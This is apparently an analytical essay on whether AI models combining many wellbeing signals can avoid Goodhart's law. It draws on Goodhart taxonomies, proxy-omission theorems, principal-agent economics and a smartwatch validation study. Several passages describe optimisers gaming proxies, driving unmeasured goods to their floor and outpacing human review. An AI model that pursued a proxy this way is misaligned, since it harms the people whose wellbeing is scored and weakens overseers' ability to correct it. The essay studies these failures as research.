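# Can dense AI sensing of wellbeing close the gap between proxy and goal?

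## The claim, the worry and the terms they use

Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. No instrument measures it directly, so governments, firms and the designers of AI systems use proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for a goal that is hard to measure. National income is a proxy for a country's welfare, clicks for what readers want, and test scores for what pupils have learned. Proxies tend to diverge from their goals, often because people use them to guide decisions. One proposed remedy is dense sensing, which means measuring the same people frequently through many signals (phone use, heart rate, written messages, voices, faces) and having an AI model combine the signals into an estimate of how those people are doing.

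Video services usually rank videos by predicted engagement. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how a model learns from many users' logged behaviour how likely each of them is to click on, like or watch a given item. The service then scores a large set of candidates and shows the highest-scoring ones in descending order. If a student nurse watches disaster clips after midnight, each view raises the score of the next such clip. Now suppose the service keeps the same videos and screen but ranks by a measure of her wellbeing instead. It asks her now and then how satisfied she is with her life, and a few times a day how she feels. With her permission, it also analyses the tone of her messages and takes her sleep and heart rate from her watch. A model learns which evenings of viewing come before bad nights and low moods, and the disaster clips sink to the bottom of the list.

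Clicks are a poor measure of wellbeing. Behavioural data gathered in bulk over-represent fast, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), so a ranking model learns what people react to, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites earlier studies in which questionnaire answers matched users' preferences more closely than their behaviour did, but few users fill in questionnaires. With dense sensing, a model would use those few answers to learn which patterns in the more plentiful signals indicate that someone is doing well, then estimate the missing answers. Much of the data would come from passive sensing, which collects data from devices without asking the person anything. To add any information about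 a person's day, the estimates must beat the person-mean baseline, which predicts that someone will feel today as they do on average.

### What wellbeing might be, and how surveys measure it

Philosophers disagree about what the estimate should measure. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) sort theories of wellbeing into four families. Hedonic theories equate wellbeing with pleasure and the absence of suffering. Desire theories equate it with getting what one wants, or what one would want if better informed. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships, autonomy and understanding, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Perfectionist theories base wellbeing on the excellent exercise of human capacities, such as courage and practical wisdom. For measurement, one can treat these as a further list of goods.

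The differences matter when somebody has to build the score. Suppose the student nurse is revising for her final exam. She sleeps little, her pulse is high and she feels dreadful, but she is doing what she most wants to do. A service that ranked videos by her mood would steer her away from the revision videos, while one that ranked them by her desires would put those first.

Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo (2024), in *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, say they surveyed this literature and came away confused about which theory is right. They conclude that this need not matter much, since people have always helped one another to live well without a settled theory, and they rely instead on lived experience and on ingredients that most theories accept. That reasoning is fair for kindness between people but less comfortable for optimisation, because an algorithm needs a number,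 and somebody must decide how much of the nurse's misery her ambition outweighs. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, counts a confused or contested goal among the four main reasons why metrics fail, because when the people involved want incompatible things, there may be no metric that tracks all of them.

Surveys handle the disagreement by asking about more than one thing. Some questions ask people to judge their life as a whole. A standard one, reproduced in the World Economic Forum's *The science of happiness can trump GDP as a guide for policy* (2016), asks people whether, taking everything together, they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Life-satisfaction questions ask for a rating on a numbered scale. Experience sampling, also known as ecological momentary assessment, asks people several times a day how they feel at that moment. The nurse might rate her life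 at eight out of ten and her afternoon at three, and both answers could be accurate. In psychology, the eudaimonic tradition looks at personal growth, meaning in life and good relations with others. The other main tradition is hedonic, and *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes Ed Diener's approach as its most prominent. That approach combines life satisfaction with the presence of positive emotions and the absence of negative ones. Van der Maden and colleagues regard self-report as the best available measure, but platforms still rely on behaviour because users will not put up with constant questions. Van der Maden and colleagues describe the research on how well behaviour matches self-report as limited and inconclusive.

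### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority uses it for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators, adding that using them to make decisions corrupts the processes they are meant to monitor. The idea is best known in Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase, which Manheim quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its link with the goal once someone uses it as a target. Overoptimisation is the worst case, in which someone pushes a proxy so far that further gains in it lower the true goal.

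Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalize the idea in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each state s of a system has a true value G(s), which the person in charge cares about but cannot see, and a proxy value M(s), which that person can see. So the person sets a threshold c and admits only states where M(s) is at least c. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by which the relation between M and G then breaks down.

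Regressional Goodhart needs only noise. If M equals G plus random error, then picking high values of M also picks high values of the error. Let both G and the error follow normal distributions, independent of each other and centred on zero. The best guess of the goal is then

E[G | M] = M × V(G) / (V(G) + V(error)),

where V stands for variance. With equal variances, a person whose reading lies two points above average is probably about one point above average in fact. In wellbeing terms, the hundred happiest-looking users of a service will include many whose watches misread them.

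How much harm this does depends on the distribution of the error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed error has only a weak effect. A higher reading still means a better life on average, though the improvement is smaller than the reading suggests. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes. M and G are then negatively correlated among the top readings, and choosing the highest reading is worse than choosing a merely high one.

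Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads outside the range in which its relation to the goal was observed. Among ordinary users, an extra hour of sleep may go with a better mood. A straight line fitted to those users' data will give the best score to someone who spends fourteen hours a day in bed, who may well be depressed.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy that predicts the goal but doesn't cause it. People in good spirits go out more, so time away from home predicts mood, but an app that sends people on needless errands will increase that time without improving their mood. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen even when the person in charge understood the original relation perfectly, because the intervention itself changes it.

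Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on how cheerful she sounds will learn to sound cheerful. Manheim and Garrabrant also put the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a bounty on dead cobras that the British supposedly offered in colonial India, which led people to breed them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the classification's adversarial category is too broad to be much use and that its regressional one hardly resembles what Goodhart described. The second objection has some force for dense sensing, because regressional error is the kind that extra sensors most obviously reduce, as independent errors tend to cancel. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also calls it the easiest kind to deal with, by discounting high readings much as the formula above does, though discounting only corrects the overestimate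 and cannot restore information hidden by noise. Extra sensors do less about error shared by all the signals, which averaging does not remove. They also don't prevent a worker from faking, or an app from changing the signal without changing the mood.

### The claim

People hoped to measure happiness directly long before AI. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", a perfect instrument that would plot a person's pleasure from moment to moment. In the early 1970s the British cybernetician Stafford Beer, then working for Salvador Allende's government in Chile, built an "algedonic meter" (from the Greek for pain and pleasure). According to Evgeny Morozov, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, citizens were to turn its dial in their living rooms, and a network would add up the readings to show officials how the nation felt about their decisions.

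In its current form, the claim rests on AI models' ability to handle messy information. Lehman and Ngo observe that institutions pursue what they measure. Nations that measure GDP pursue GDP, and platforms that measure clicks become very good at keeping people hooked. Wellbeing is hard to measure because it is qualitative and depends on the whole of a person's life, so institutions settled on cruder metrics. A standardised test, for example, is so coarse that a pupil can score well without thinking critically. Foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, make wellbeing easier to measure. They can infer emotions from messages, detect conflict and interview people about how a product affects them. An AI tutor could assess a pupil's thinking by asking questions, as a good teacher does. Lehman and Ngo propose safeguards, including that nobody should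 optimise the measures directly.

In a separate essay, *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, Ngo proposes a tool that would ask people after a conversation with an AI model how it made them feel, whether they felt more able to make their own choices, and how far they achieved what they came for. Each question reflects a different theory of wellbeing. She argues that tracking more metrics makes it more likely that some will make up for the weaknesses of any one.

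In *GDP 5.0*, Warin and Elimam (2025) focus on nations. They note that Simon Kuznets, who drew up the first US national income accounts, warned Congress in 1934 that national income is a poor guide to welfare. They propose using AI to combine satellite images, sensor readings, phone locations and the mood of social-media posts in dashboards that update as data arrive. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), writing about employers in *Optimising for Flourishing*, argue that good surveys are too expensive and slow for a firm that is adopting AI quickly, so the firm needs real-time indicators alongside them.

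Advocates of bodily measures also argue that answering questions takes effort and cannot go on all day, that people misjudge their own state, and that animals and small children cannot answer at all. A pulse or a facial expression, they say, can be recorded continuously without asking questions. *AI-Driven Analysis of the Effects of Recreational Activities to Well-Being* (2026), a survey of such work, foresees AI systems that both assess a person's state and recommend a suitable pastime.

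The claim that finer measurement comes closer to the goal needs different evidence from the claim that it is harder to game. Manheim gives a reason to accept the first and hesitate over the second. A basketball team that picks players by a weighted sum of height, athleticism, skill and experience will do better than one that picks by height alone, but he considers the sum only a partial solution without a causal account of what makes a good player. The choice of weights matters too. Dimitri Zenghelis and other economists, in a letter to the UN Secretary-General reported in the Bennett School's *Beyond GDP* (2026), argue that if every wellbeing indicator is a core measure of progress, then none is. Combining forty signals into one estimate also sets their relative importance, even if nobody examines the weights.

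### The worry

Critics fear that more signals mean more targets for manipulation. The risk depends on each signal's manipulation cost, which is the effort or other resources a person or system needs to move the signal without changing what it stands for. Putting cheerful words in a message takes almost no effort, while sleeping regularly for a month takes a lot and may actually make the person feel better. Someone who wants a higher score will start with the signals that are easiest to fake. Adding ten such signals to a model that uses one hard-to-fake signal may therefore make the model easier to fool, depending on how it weighs them.

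Surveillance is another worry. A system that tracks mood through the day must continually collect data about people's bodies, movements and conversations, and whoever holds the data learns things that an employer, an insurer or a government could use against those people. Proponents recognise this risk, and Ruan and colleagues sketch a hypothetical workplace trial in which individual answers stay confidential and the employer sees only aggregate results.

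The remaining fear concerns unmeasured goods, which matter to wellbeing or have value of their own but aren't captured by any signal. Lehman and Ngo themselves give the example of a wellbeing measure that leaves out autonomy. An AI system that optimises it might make people happy by making their decisions for them. Laukkonen and colleagues warn of the same paternalism and want users to decide what a system should promote on their behalf. Formal work on incomplete objectives suggests that the loss from such omissions can be severe. A richer set of sensors leaves out less, but it may also make the remaining omissions harder to notice, because a large set of measurements looks complete.

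### Describing, evaluating, targeting

How serious these worries are depends on what the signal is used for. A health ministry that charts the nation's mood each week uses the signal to describe, so it needs readings that broadly match how people are. A city that compares mood before and after it closes a street to cars uses the signal to evaluate a policy. For that, the signal must also change when the policy changes people's lives, and only then. Ruan and colleagues note that the use of support services can rise because more people are in distress or because help has become easier to get. Usage figures might therefore track distress well enough in ordinary years but mislead someone evaluating a programme that opens new clinics.

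The video service that ranks by estimated wellbeing uses the signal as a target. So does a developer who trains an AI system to get higher scores from a reward model, which is a model that scores the system's outputs. A signal used this way has to stay linked to wellbeing while the ranking or training pushes, perhaps very hard, to raise it. A difference in speed makes this harder. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that wellbeing changes slowly while optimisation runs in fast cycles, which tempts designers to optimise whatever changes quickly.

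Authors often shift from one use of a measure to another. Ruan and colleagues set a target for AI systems with the objective R = αΠ + βF, in which Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and the weight β approaches one as society grows richer. Elsewhere in the same paper, they insist that their measure is not a ready-made reward function, and they set conditions that belong to evaluation. A firm should extend an AI system only if, among other things, no important dimension of flourishing falls below an agreed floor and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. In their invented example, a system fails this test because workers lose autonomy and security, even though output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent. A reader could accept this test for deciding whether to extend a system and still reject R as the objective the system should maximise.

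A signal can also become a target without anyone redesigning it. Ngo would publish her ratings so that AI companies compete on them, and a company that competes on a rating treats it as a target, whatever its collectors intended. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a broader argument that algorithmic systems reshape the things they are meant to measure. This limits what a validation study can establish. If volunteers wear a watch for a month, with nothing to gain from any particular reading, and the readings follow their moods, the study supports using the watch to describe people like them, but it doesn't show what the readings would mean if the volunteers' pay depended on them.

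## What theory says about adding measurements

Researchers have worked out some of what happens when somebody adds measurements to a score. Statisticians have studied noise, AI researchers the goods that the score leaves out, and economists the people whose pay depends on it. Their results are theorems or simple calculations, which hold wherever their assumptions do, so for dense sensing the assumptions need as much attention as the conclusions.

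### Averaging noisy signals

Suppose that a watch, a phone and other devices give n signals of how well a person is doing. Signal i is

X_i = W + S + E_i,

where W is the person's wellbeing, S is an error that all the signals share, and E_i is an error peculiar to signal i. Across people, W has variance 1, S has variance 0.25 and each E_i has variance 4, and all of them are independent of one another. A single signal is therefore mostly noise. The shared error might come from the body: pulse, typing speed and the pitch of the voice all rise with excitement, and they rise with fear too. It might also come from training. If developers teach a model what wellbeing looks like from questionnaires, and some people habitually rate their lives higher than they find them, every signal inherits the exaggeration.

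Averaging leaves W and S whole, because every signal contains them, and divides the variance of the individual errors by n. The average therefore has variance 1 + 0.25 + 4/n. Its covariance with W is 1, since neither kind of error varies with W. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and W has standard deviation 1, so

correlation = 1 / √(1.25 + 4/n).

One signal has a correlation of 0.44 with wellbeing. Combining four signals raises the correlation to 0.67, and combining sixteen raises it to 0.82. With 100 signals it is still only 0.88, and adding more can never raise it above 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

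Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied ceilings of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that sources with dependent errors carry only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the example, the errors of any two signals have a correlation of just 0.06 (0.25 divided by 4.25), which a validation study could easily miss. Yet sixteen such signals carry only as much information as eight and a half independent signals of the same quality, and infinitely many carry only as much as seventeen.

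A different sort of signal can raise the ceiling, which no number of extra watches can do. Suppose a developer measures S itself, perhaps by recording room temperature if heat speeds up everyone's pulse. Even a poor reading, with an error variance of 0.25, lets the model remove half the variance of the shared error, which raises the ceiling from 0.89 to 0.94.

All these figures assume that nobody is trying to influence the readings. But the person wearing the sensors, or an algorithm that chooses what that person sees, might try to raise the average. Raising S by one unit lifts the average as much as raising W by one unit, however many signals there are. An optimiser that can raise S more easily than W will mostly raise S, and the score will climb while the person's life stays much the same. The correlation will also fall, because S will rise more for some people than for others. If this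 increases the variance of S from 0.25 to 4, the average of even infinitely many signals has a correlation of only 0.45 with wellbeing, about the same as a single signal had before anyone interfered.

Averaging does protect against tampering with one device. In a system with a hundred signals, a worker who fakes her watch reading gains a hundredth of what she would gain if the watch were the only signal. This protection is lost if one trick moves all the signals together. In Manheim's example, a school tests more subjects to measure learning more broadly, but this achieves nothing if the pupils cheat on tests.

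A hundred signals therefore need the same validation as a single watch, under the pressures they will face in use, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends. The paper adds that stronger optimisation does not always do harm. As with the power-law errors described earlier, the outcome depends largely on how common extreme errors are compared with extreme values of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. With many sensors, the individual errors mostly cancel, so the outcome then depends on how often the shared error is enormous.

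### Leaving something out

The averaging example treats wellbeing as one quantity that every signal reflects, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats it as many. In the paper's model, a state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and her utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a cost function, which also rises with each attribute, determines which states are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and omits the rest. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

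Their Theorem 1 shows that if this process settles, every unmeasured attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose an unmeasured attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a measured attribute. The proxy would rise, so the process had not settled. The robot lowers unmeasured attributes only because they use resources and contribute nothing to its score.

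An attribute can fall to its floor without disaster. Theorem 2 gives the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy will bring utility down to any chosen level, or below it, if an unmeasured attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states better than that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase requires. Along with some technical conditions, it is enough that each attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows and eventually falls towards zero.

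The paper's example is a video or news feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing. It limits the sum of the squares of the attributes to 100. This limit departs from the paper's model, because pushing an attribute further below zero increases its square and so uses up resources instead of freeing them. An optimiser given only two of the four attributes would therefore leave the other two at zero, and total utility would be 14 instead of a possible 20.

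A cost function that fits the model gives harsher results. Suppose the four attributes are a person's rest, mood, friendships and say over her own life, and utility is their sum. An attribute at level s costs s if s is negative and s + s²/10 if s is positive. The budget is 30, and no attribute can fall below −30. The best outcome puts each attribute at 5. Each then costs 7.5, which uses the whole budget, and utility is 20.

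If rest is the only attribute measured, the optimiser drives the other three to −30. This frees 30 units of resources from each, which with the original budget gives the optimiser 120 units to use on rest. That raises rest to 30, because a level of 30 requires 30 + 900/10 = 120 units. Utility is then 30 − 90 = −60. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

| Attributes measured | Level of each measured attribute | Level of each unmeasured attribute | Utility |
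|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −30 | −60 |
| 2 | 16.8 | −30 | −26 |
| 3 | 10 | −30 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | none left | 20 |

Each added measure helps, and this would hold with other numbers too, provided that utility is a sum and the proxy gives each attribute its proper weight. An optimiser that gains a fourth measure could still choose the state it chose with three, and it will move only if another state is truly better. But if the person started with every attribute at 3, which uses about half the budget, her utility was 12. Optimising any incomplete set of attributes leaves her worse off than that, even when three of the four are measured.

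The floor matters as much as the number of measures. With three attributes measured and a floor of 0 under the fourth, the optimiser has 30 to divide among the three. Each reaches 6.2, and utility is 18.5. With a floor of −90, it has 120 to divide, each measured attribute reaches 15.6, and utility is 46.8 − 90, or about −43. The person who starts with a utility of 12 ends up where she started if the floor is about −11. So a rule that stops her say over her own life from falling below zero gives her nearly all the benefit of a perfect sensor for it, and may be easier to build.

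The theorems depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is diminishing returns. If each unit of every attribute always took the same amount of resources, the optimiser would trade one unit of friendship for one unit of rest, and utility would stay at 30 whatever it did. The second is that letting one good decline always frees resources for the others, which is often false for wellbeing. If a person's mood depends on her friends, harming her friendships would make it harder for a system to raise her mood, whether or not the system can measure them. The theorems apply to goods that compete for resources, for example when an app fills the evenings she would have spent with other people.

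Dense sensing will often measure a good poorly rather than miss it completely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit attributes, while a proxy might respond to every attribute and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues derive a condition under which proxies of this second kind can also be catastrophic.

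The four-attribute example shows how that can happen. Suppose the proxy gives rest, mood and friendships a weight of 1 but gives the person's say over her life a smaller weight, w. At w = 0.5 the harm is small, and utility ends at 18.8. At any weight below one third, the optimiser drives the fourth attribute to −30, as if nobody had measured it. Even with the other three at 10, an extra unit of resources still raises one of them by a third of a unit, which adds more to the score than the loss in the fourth attribute takes away.

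A model fitted to data gives low weights to noisy signals, just as a sensible judge discounts a high reading. Suppose the fourth attribute is measured only by signals like those in the averaging example. With one signal, the fitted weight is 1/5.25, or 0.19, and optimisation ends at a utility of 0. With three signals, the weight is 0.39 and utility is 11. With sixteen, the weight is 0.67 and utility is 19.5. Extra signals for a neglected good can therefore raise utility substantially, even when each is poor. The calculation assumes that the optimiser can change the attribute but not the errors. If it can easily raise the shared error, the sixteen signals give much less protection.

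Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a proxy must be. Their simplest case has finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect, and testers accept a proxy if it disagrees with human values in no more than a set share of those states. If that tolerance allows even one disagreement, some catastrophic proxy will pass. Their example is a railway junction with four settings, where the proxy matches human values on three but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains collide. The theorem shows that such a proxy can pass the test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. Still, it explains why a wellbeing model that is right on nearly every ordinary day may be a poor target for maximisation, since optimisation will steer towards the days on which the model is wrong.

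More data about people's preferences would help, and Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much a very capable optimiser would need. They derive the minimum number of bits that a fixed objective must contain about what its designer values for it to be safe to optimise. This is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must list before one of them turns out to be attainable. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes for one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but human preferences surely have more structure than that, so we can't infer much about wellbeing sensors from the size of the estimate.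 It is more useful to notice that only information about what the designer values counts towards the minimum, and a sensor can collect a lot of data that contains little of it. For example, a watch that records a pulse every second measures the wearer's heart in detail but gives almost no information about how she would trade friendship against rest.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy that improves on the starting point when optimised by some limited amount. In the four-attribute example, every attribute starts at 3 and three are measured. If the optimiser uses the spare budget before it takes anything from the fourth attribute, the measured attributes rise to 5.6 and utility rises from 12 to 19.7, close to the best possible. The optimiser then drains the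 fourth attribute and utility falls to 0, so a trial that ended before this decline would look like a success.

Several authors therefore recommend stopping short of the maximum. Cross and colleagues point to quantilisers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of taking the single best. Manheim suggests treating a metric as a minimum standard, but warns that limits turn into targets. He writes that after regulators capped the working hours of airline crews, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

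### Rewarding the part that someone can measure

Economists have studied for decades how pay that depends on a score should take account of an employee's own tastes and habits. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. The company wanted him to collect data from all its factories for a planning model with thousands of variables, to help head office decide where to invest. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. After some months he recommended giving up the big model, and he built small ones that individual factories could use for their own planning.

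His early theory was nevertheless favourable to extra data. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who cannot see how hard an employee works. She sees only a result x, which depends on his effort a and on luck. He dislikes both effort and risk. A fixed wage gives him no reason to exert himself, while pay by results exposes him to bad luck, for which he wants compensation. Now the employer can also see a signal y, such as a supervisor's notes. Holmström calls the signal valuable if some contract that uses both x and y makes both parties better off than the best contract that uses x alone. He proves that y is valuable if and only if it is informative about effort beyond what x already reveals. Formally, y is uninformative when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors,

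f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that effort affects only the factor without y.

One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine keeps running. The machine may fail because of a part he maintains or one he can't control. Finding out which part failed allows a better contract, because he no longer bears the whole risk of failures outside his control. Signals about luck are therefore valuable as well as signals about effort, much as a measure of the shared error raised the ceiling in the averaging example. A useful signal keeps its value even when it is noisy, because the contract can make a very small part of his pay depend on it.

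The theorem assumes that the signal costs nothing and that the contract can take any form. Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help if the parties use only simple contracts, such as pay that rises in a straight line with the measure. He also notes that the theorem does not determine how much a signal is worth. The employee in the model chooses only how hard to work.

When rewards influence only one choice, better measurement is also a reason to make them stronger. In the linear version of the model, the best share of the measured result to pay out is 1/(1 + rcσ²), where r is the employee's dislike of risk, c is how steeply effort becomes more tiring, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If rc is 1 and the errors are those in the averaging example, the best share is 19 per cent with one signal and 67 per cent with sixteen.

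Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show how this advice goes wrong when a job has several parts. They take up a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that tests cover and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills perfectly and the rest not at all. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ the value of a little more effort on the rest, and k the amount by which effort on the rest shrinks when effort on basic skills grows by one unit. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, their formula for the best reward reduces to

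reward = B₁ − kB₂.

If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, each worth 1, and do not compete (k = 0), the best reward is the full value, 1. At k = 0.5 the best reward is 0.5, and as k approaches 1 it approaches zero, even though the test measures basic skills without error. If the untested teaching is three times as valuable and k is 0.5, the school should in principle pay teachers less when scores go up. But k can also be negative, when pupils who have the basics are easier to interest in everything else. The best reward is then higher than if the tasks were unrelated.

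Their starkest result concerns a homeowner who can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not how careful and courteous the contractor is. If the job is worthless without some care, and each hour spent on one aspect is taken from the other, then the best linear contract is a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality would move all the contractor's effort to punctuality. This holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

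The two papers are consistent, although one finds that every informative signal has value and the other that an employer may do best to ignore a perfect one. Their models differ in what the employee can do. In the 1979 model the employee has only one task, so a reward can only increase effort or leave it unchanged. In the 1991 model a reward also moves effort from one task to another, and the signal contains no information about the task that loses it. In both models, an employer who is free to give a signal no weight cannot be worse off for having it. Whether the signal helps her depends on which task it measures. In the contractor example, a tenth reading of punctuality is worthless to the homeowner, but a rough reading of carefulness, perhaps from a neighbour who looks in, would let her introduce modest rewards for both.

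For dense sensing, this suggests using the next sensor to measure whatever the score neglects, even poorly, instead of improving a signal that is already good. Manheim makes the same recommendation for schools. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, science, art and physical education count for nothing, and even crude measures of them can help a lot. Measuring the same things more often is no substitute. Holmström's lecture describes how the US bank Wells Fargo checked its branch managers' sales performance daily and tightened its sales goals, until some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The bank earned about $2.6 million from those accounts and faced $185 million in penalties.

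Some evidence suggests that firms behave as the theory predicts. Holmström and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies, some of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent agents in others. The best predictor that a company would employ its own salespeople was difficulty in measuring what each person sold. This fits the model, in which employees get weaker rewards than independent agents. The studies did not cover the salespeople's wellbeing.

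Weak rewards work in these models because people do some good work without them. Holmström and Milgrom assume that employees enjoy working up to a point and, on a fixed wage, are willing to divide their time as the employer prefers. A ranking algorithm has no such inclinations, and the closest counterpart is its behaviour before training on the new score. The equivalent of a weak reward is therefore a penalty for moving far from that behaviour. Goldilocks' Law relies on a penalty of this kind.

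### Holding things still and checking often

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The simpler is to forbid the robot to change any unmeasured attribute. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility, provided the proxy values the measured attributes correctly given the current state of the others. In the four-attribute example, a person who starts with 3 of each attribute and keeps 3 of the fourth ends with a utility of 19.7 instead of 0. But someone has to hold a large and partly unknown set of things constant. A video service can promise not to alter its users' friendships, but it has no setting that keeps them unchanged.

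The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Without further assumptions, this achieves nothing in the worst case, because the robot could wreck an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the person next looks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from unmeasured attributes only what it uses. They prove that if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest current sensitivity, utility rises with the proxy as long as the world stays near its present state. In the example, these are the attributes the person has least of.

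Suppose the nurse's rest is at 1 and her friendships are at 8, for a sum of 9, with the same costs as before and her other two attributes left aside. She asks the system to improve her rest, and it does so by lowering her friendships. When both reach 5.1, the sum is 10.2, the best she can get from those resources. If nobody intervenes, rest rises to 8 while friendships fall to 1, and the sum is 9 again. If the system continues until her friendships reach −30, the sum is −13. She ends up better off only if she changes its instructions before her rest reaches 8.

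Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that improvement is certain if the robot cannot move the world outside the region where the current proxy is reliable before the next review. The farthest it can move the world in that time is its top speed multiplied by the interval between reviews. Repeated reviews can then continue to improve the outcome until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. If the two remedies are combined, so that each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the robot holds everything else fixed, the process converges on the best possible state. They concede that each assumption is hard to satisfy in practice.

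Dense sensing could help with the reviews by detecting harm sooner. Say an unmeasured attribute drops by 0.5, and each reading has an error variance of 4. Averaging 64 readings cuts the standard error to 0.25, half the size of the drop. That takes about two months at one reading a day and four days at sixteen a day. The real gain would be smaller, because one bad night affects all of the next day's readings, and because frequent readings cannot reveal harm that has not happened yet, such as loneliness that may set in months after a person stops seeing her friends.

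The reviewer in the model also sees every attribute, including those outside the current proxy. Sensors help her only if they cover attributes the system is not currently pursuing, which is a reason to keep some signals out of the target and use them to decide when to change it. She must also know how much each attribute matters now. Sensors measure only the level of each attribute, so somebody still has to ask the person how much each one matters to them.

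The guarantee depends on how fast the system changes as well as on the interval between reviews. If readings arrive sixteen times as often, the reviewer can review sixteen times as often. But a ranking algorithm that learns from the same readings may also change what people see sixteen times as fast, and then the guarantee is no stronger than before.

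## How well phones, wearables and brain scans track how people feel

In the averaging example, a single signal had a correlation of 0.44 with wellbeing, but that figure came from invented variances. Researchers who compare data from real phones and watches with people's own reports usually find a weaker correlation, even when a model combines everything the device records. Some studies report models that explain about half of the variation in people's moods, but the same data can produce either kind of result, depending on how the researchers set up the test.

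### Testing a sensor

To validate a sensor, researchers collect signals from volunteers' devices, ask the volunteers how they feel, fit a model that predicts the answers from the signals, and test it on answers that were not used to fit it. Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, did this with 242 outpatients in Berlin who were about to begin therapy for depression, anxiety and related disorders. A smartwatch recorded each patient's heart rate, steps and activity, and a phone app recorded location. Eight times a day for two weeks, the app asked the patient to rate eight unpleasant emotions, such as sadness, nervousness and shame, on a scale from 1 to 7 for how strongly they felt each one. The average of the eight ratings measured negative affect, or unpleasant feeling. The models estimated this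 average from the previous two hours of sensor data, the time and the weather.

Testing a model on later data from the people it was fitted to shows how well it would work for existing users, while testing it on people left out of the fitting shows how well it would work for new ones. Hammelrath and colleagues did both, setting 24 patients aside entirely for the second test. For the other 218, they fitted the models to the first 80 per cent of each patient's answers and tested them on the rest. If they had shuffled the answers first, a model could have learned from a patient's Tuesday morning and Tuesday evening before predicting Tuesday afternoon, but a working service would not have the evening's answers yet.

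The table shows how much of the variance in negative affect each prediction explained. A perfect prediction would score 100 per cent, predicting the average of the test answers for everybody would score zero, and anything worse than that would score below zero. The random forest is a standard model that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

| Prediction | Known patients, later days | New patients |
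|---|---|---|
| Average of all patients | −0.3% | −4.3% |
| Random forest with sensor data, time and weather | 1.2% | −2.5% |
| Each patient's own average | 51.2% | 28.7% (using their earlier answers) |
| Neural network with the same data and a learned profile of each patient | 51.6% | 29.3% (using their earlier answers) |

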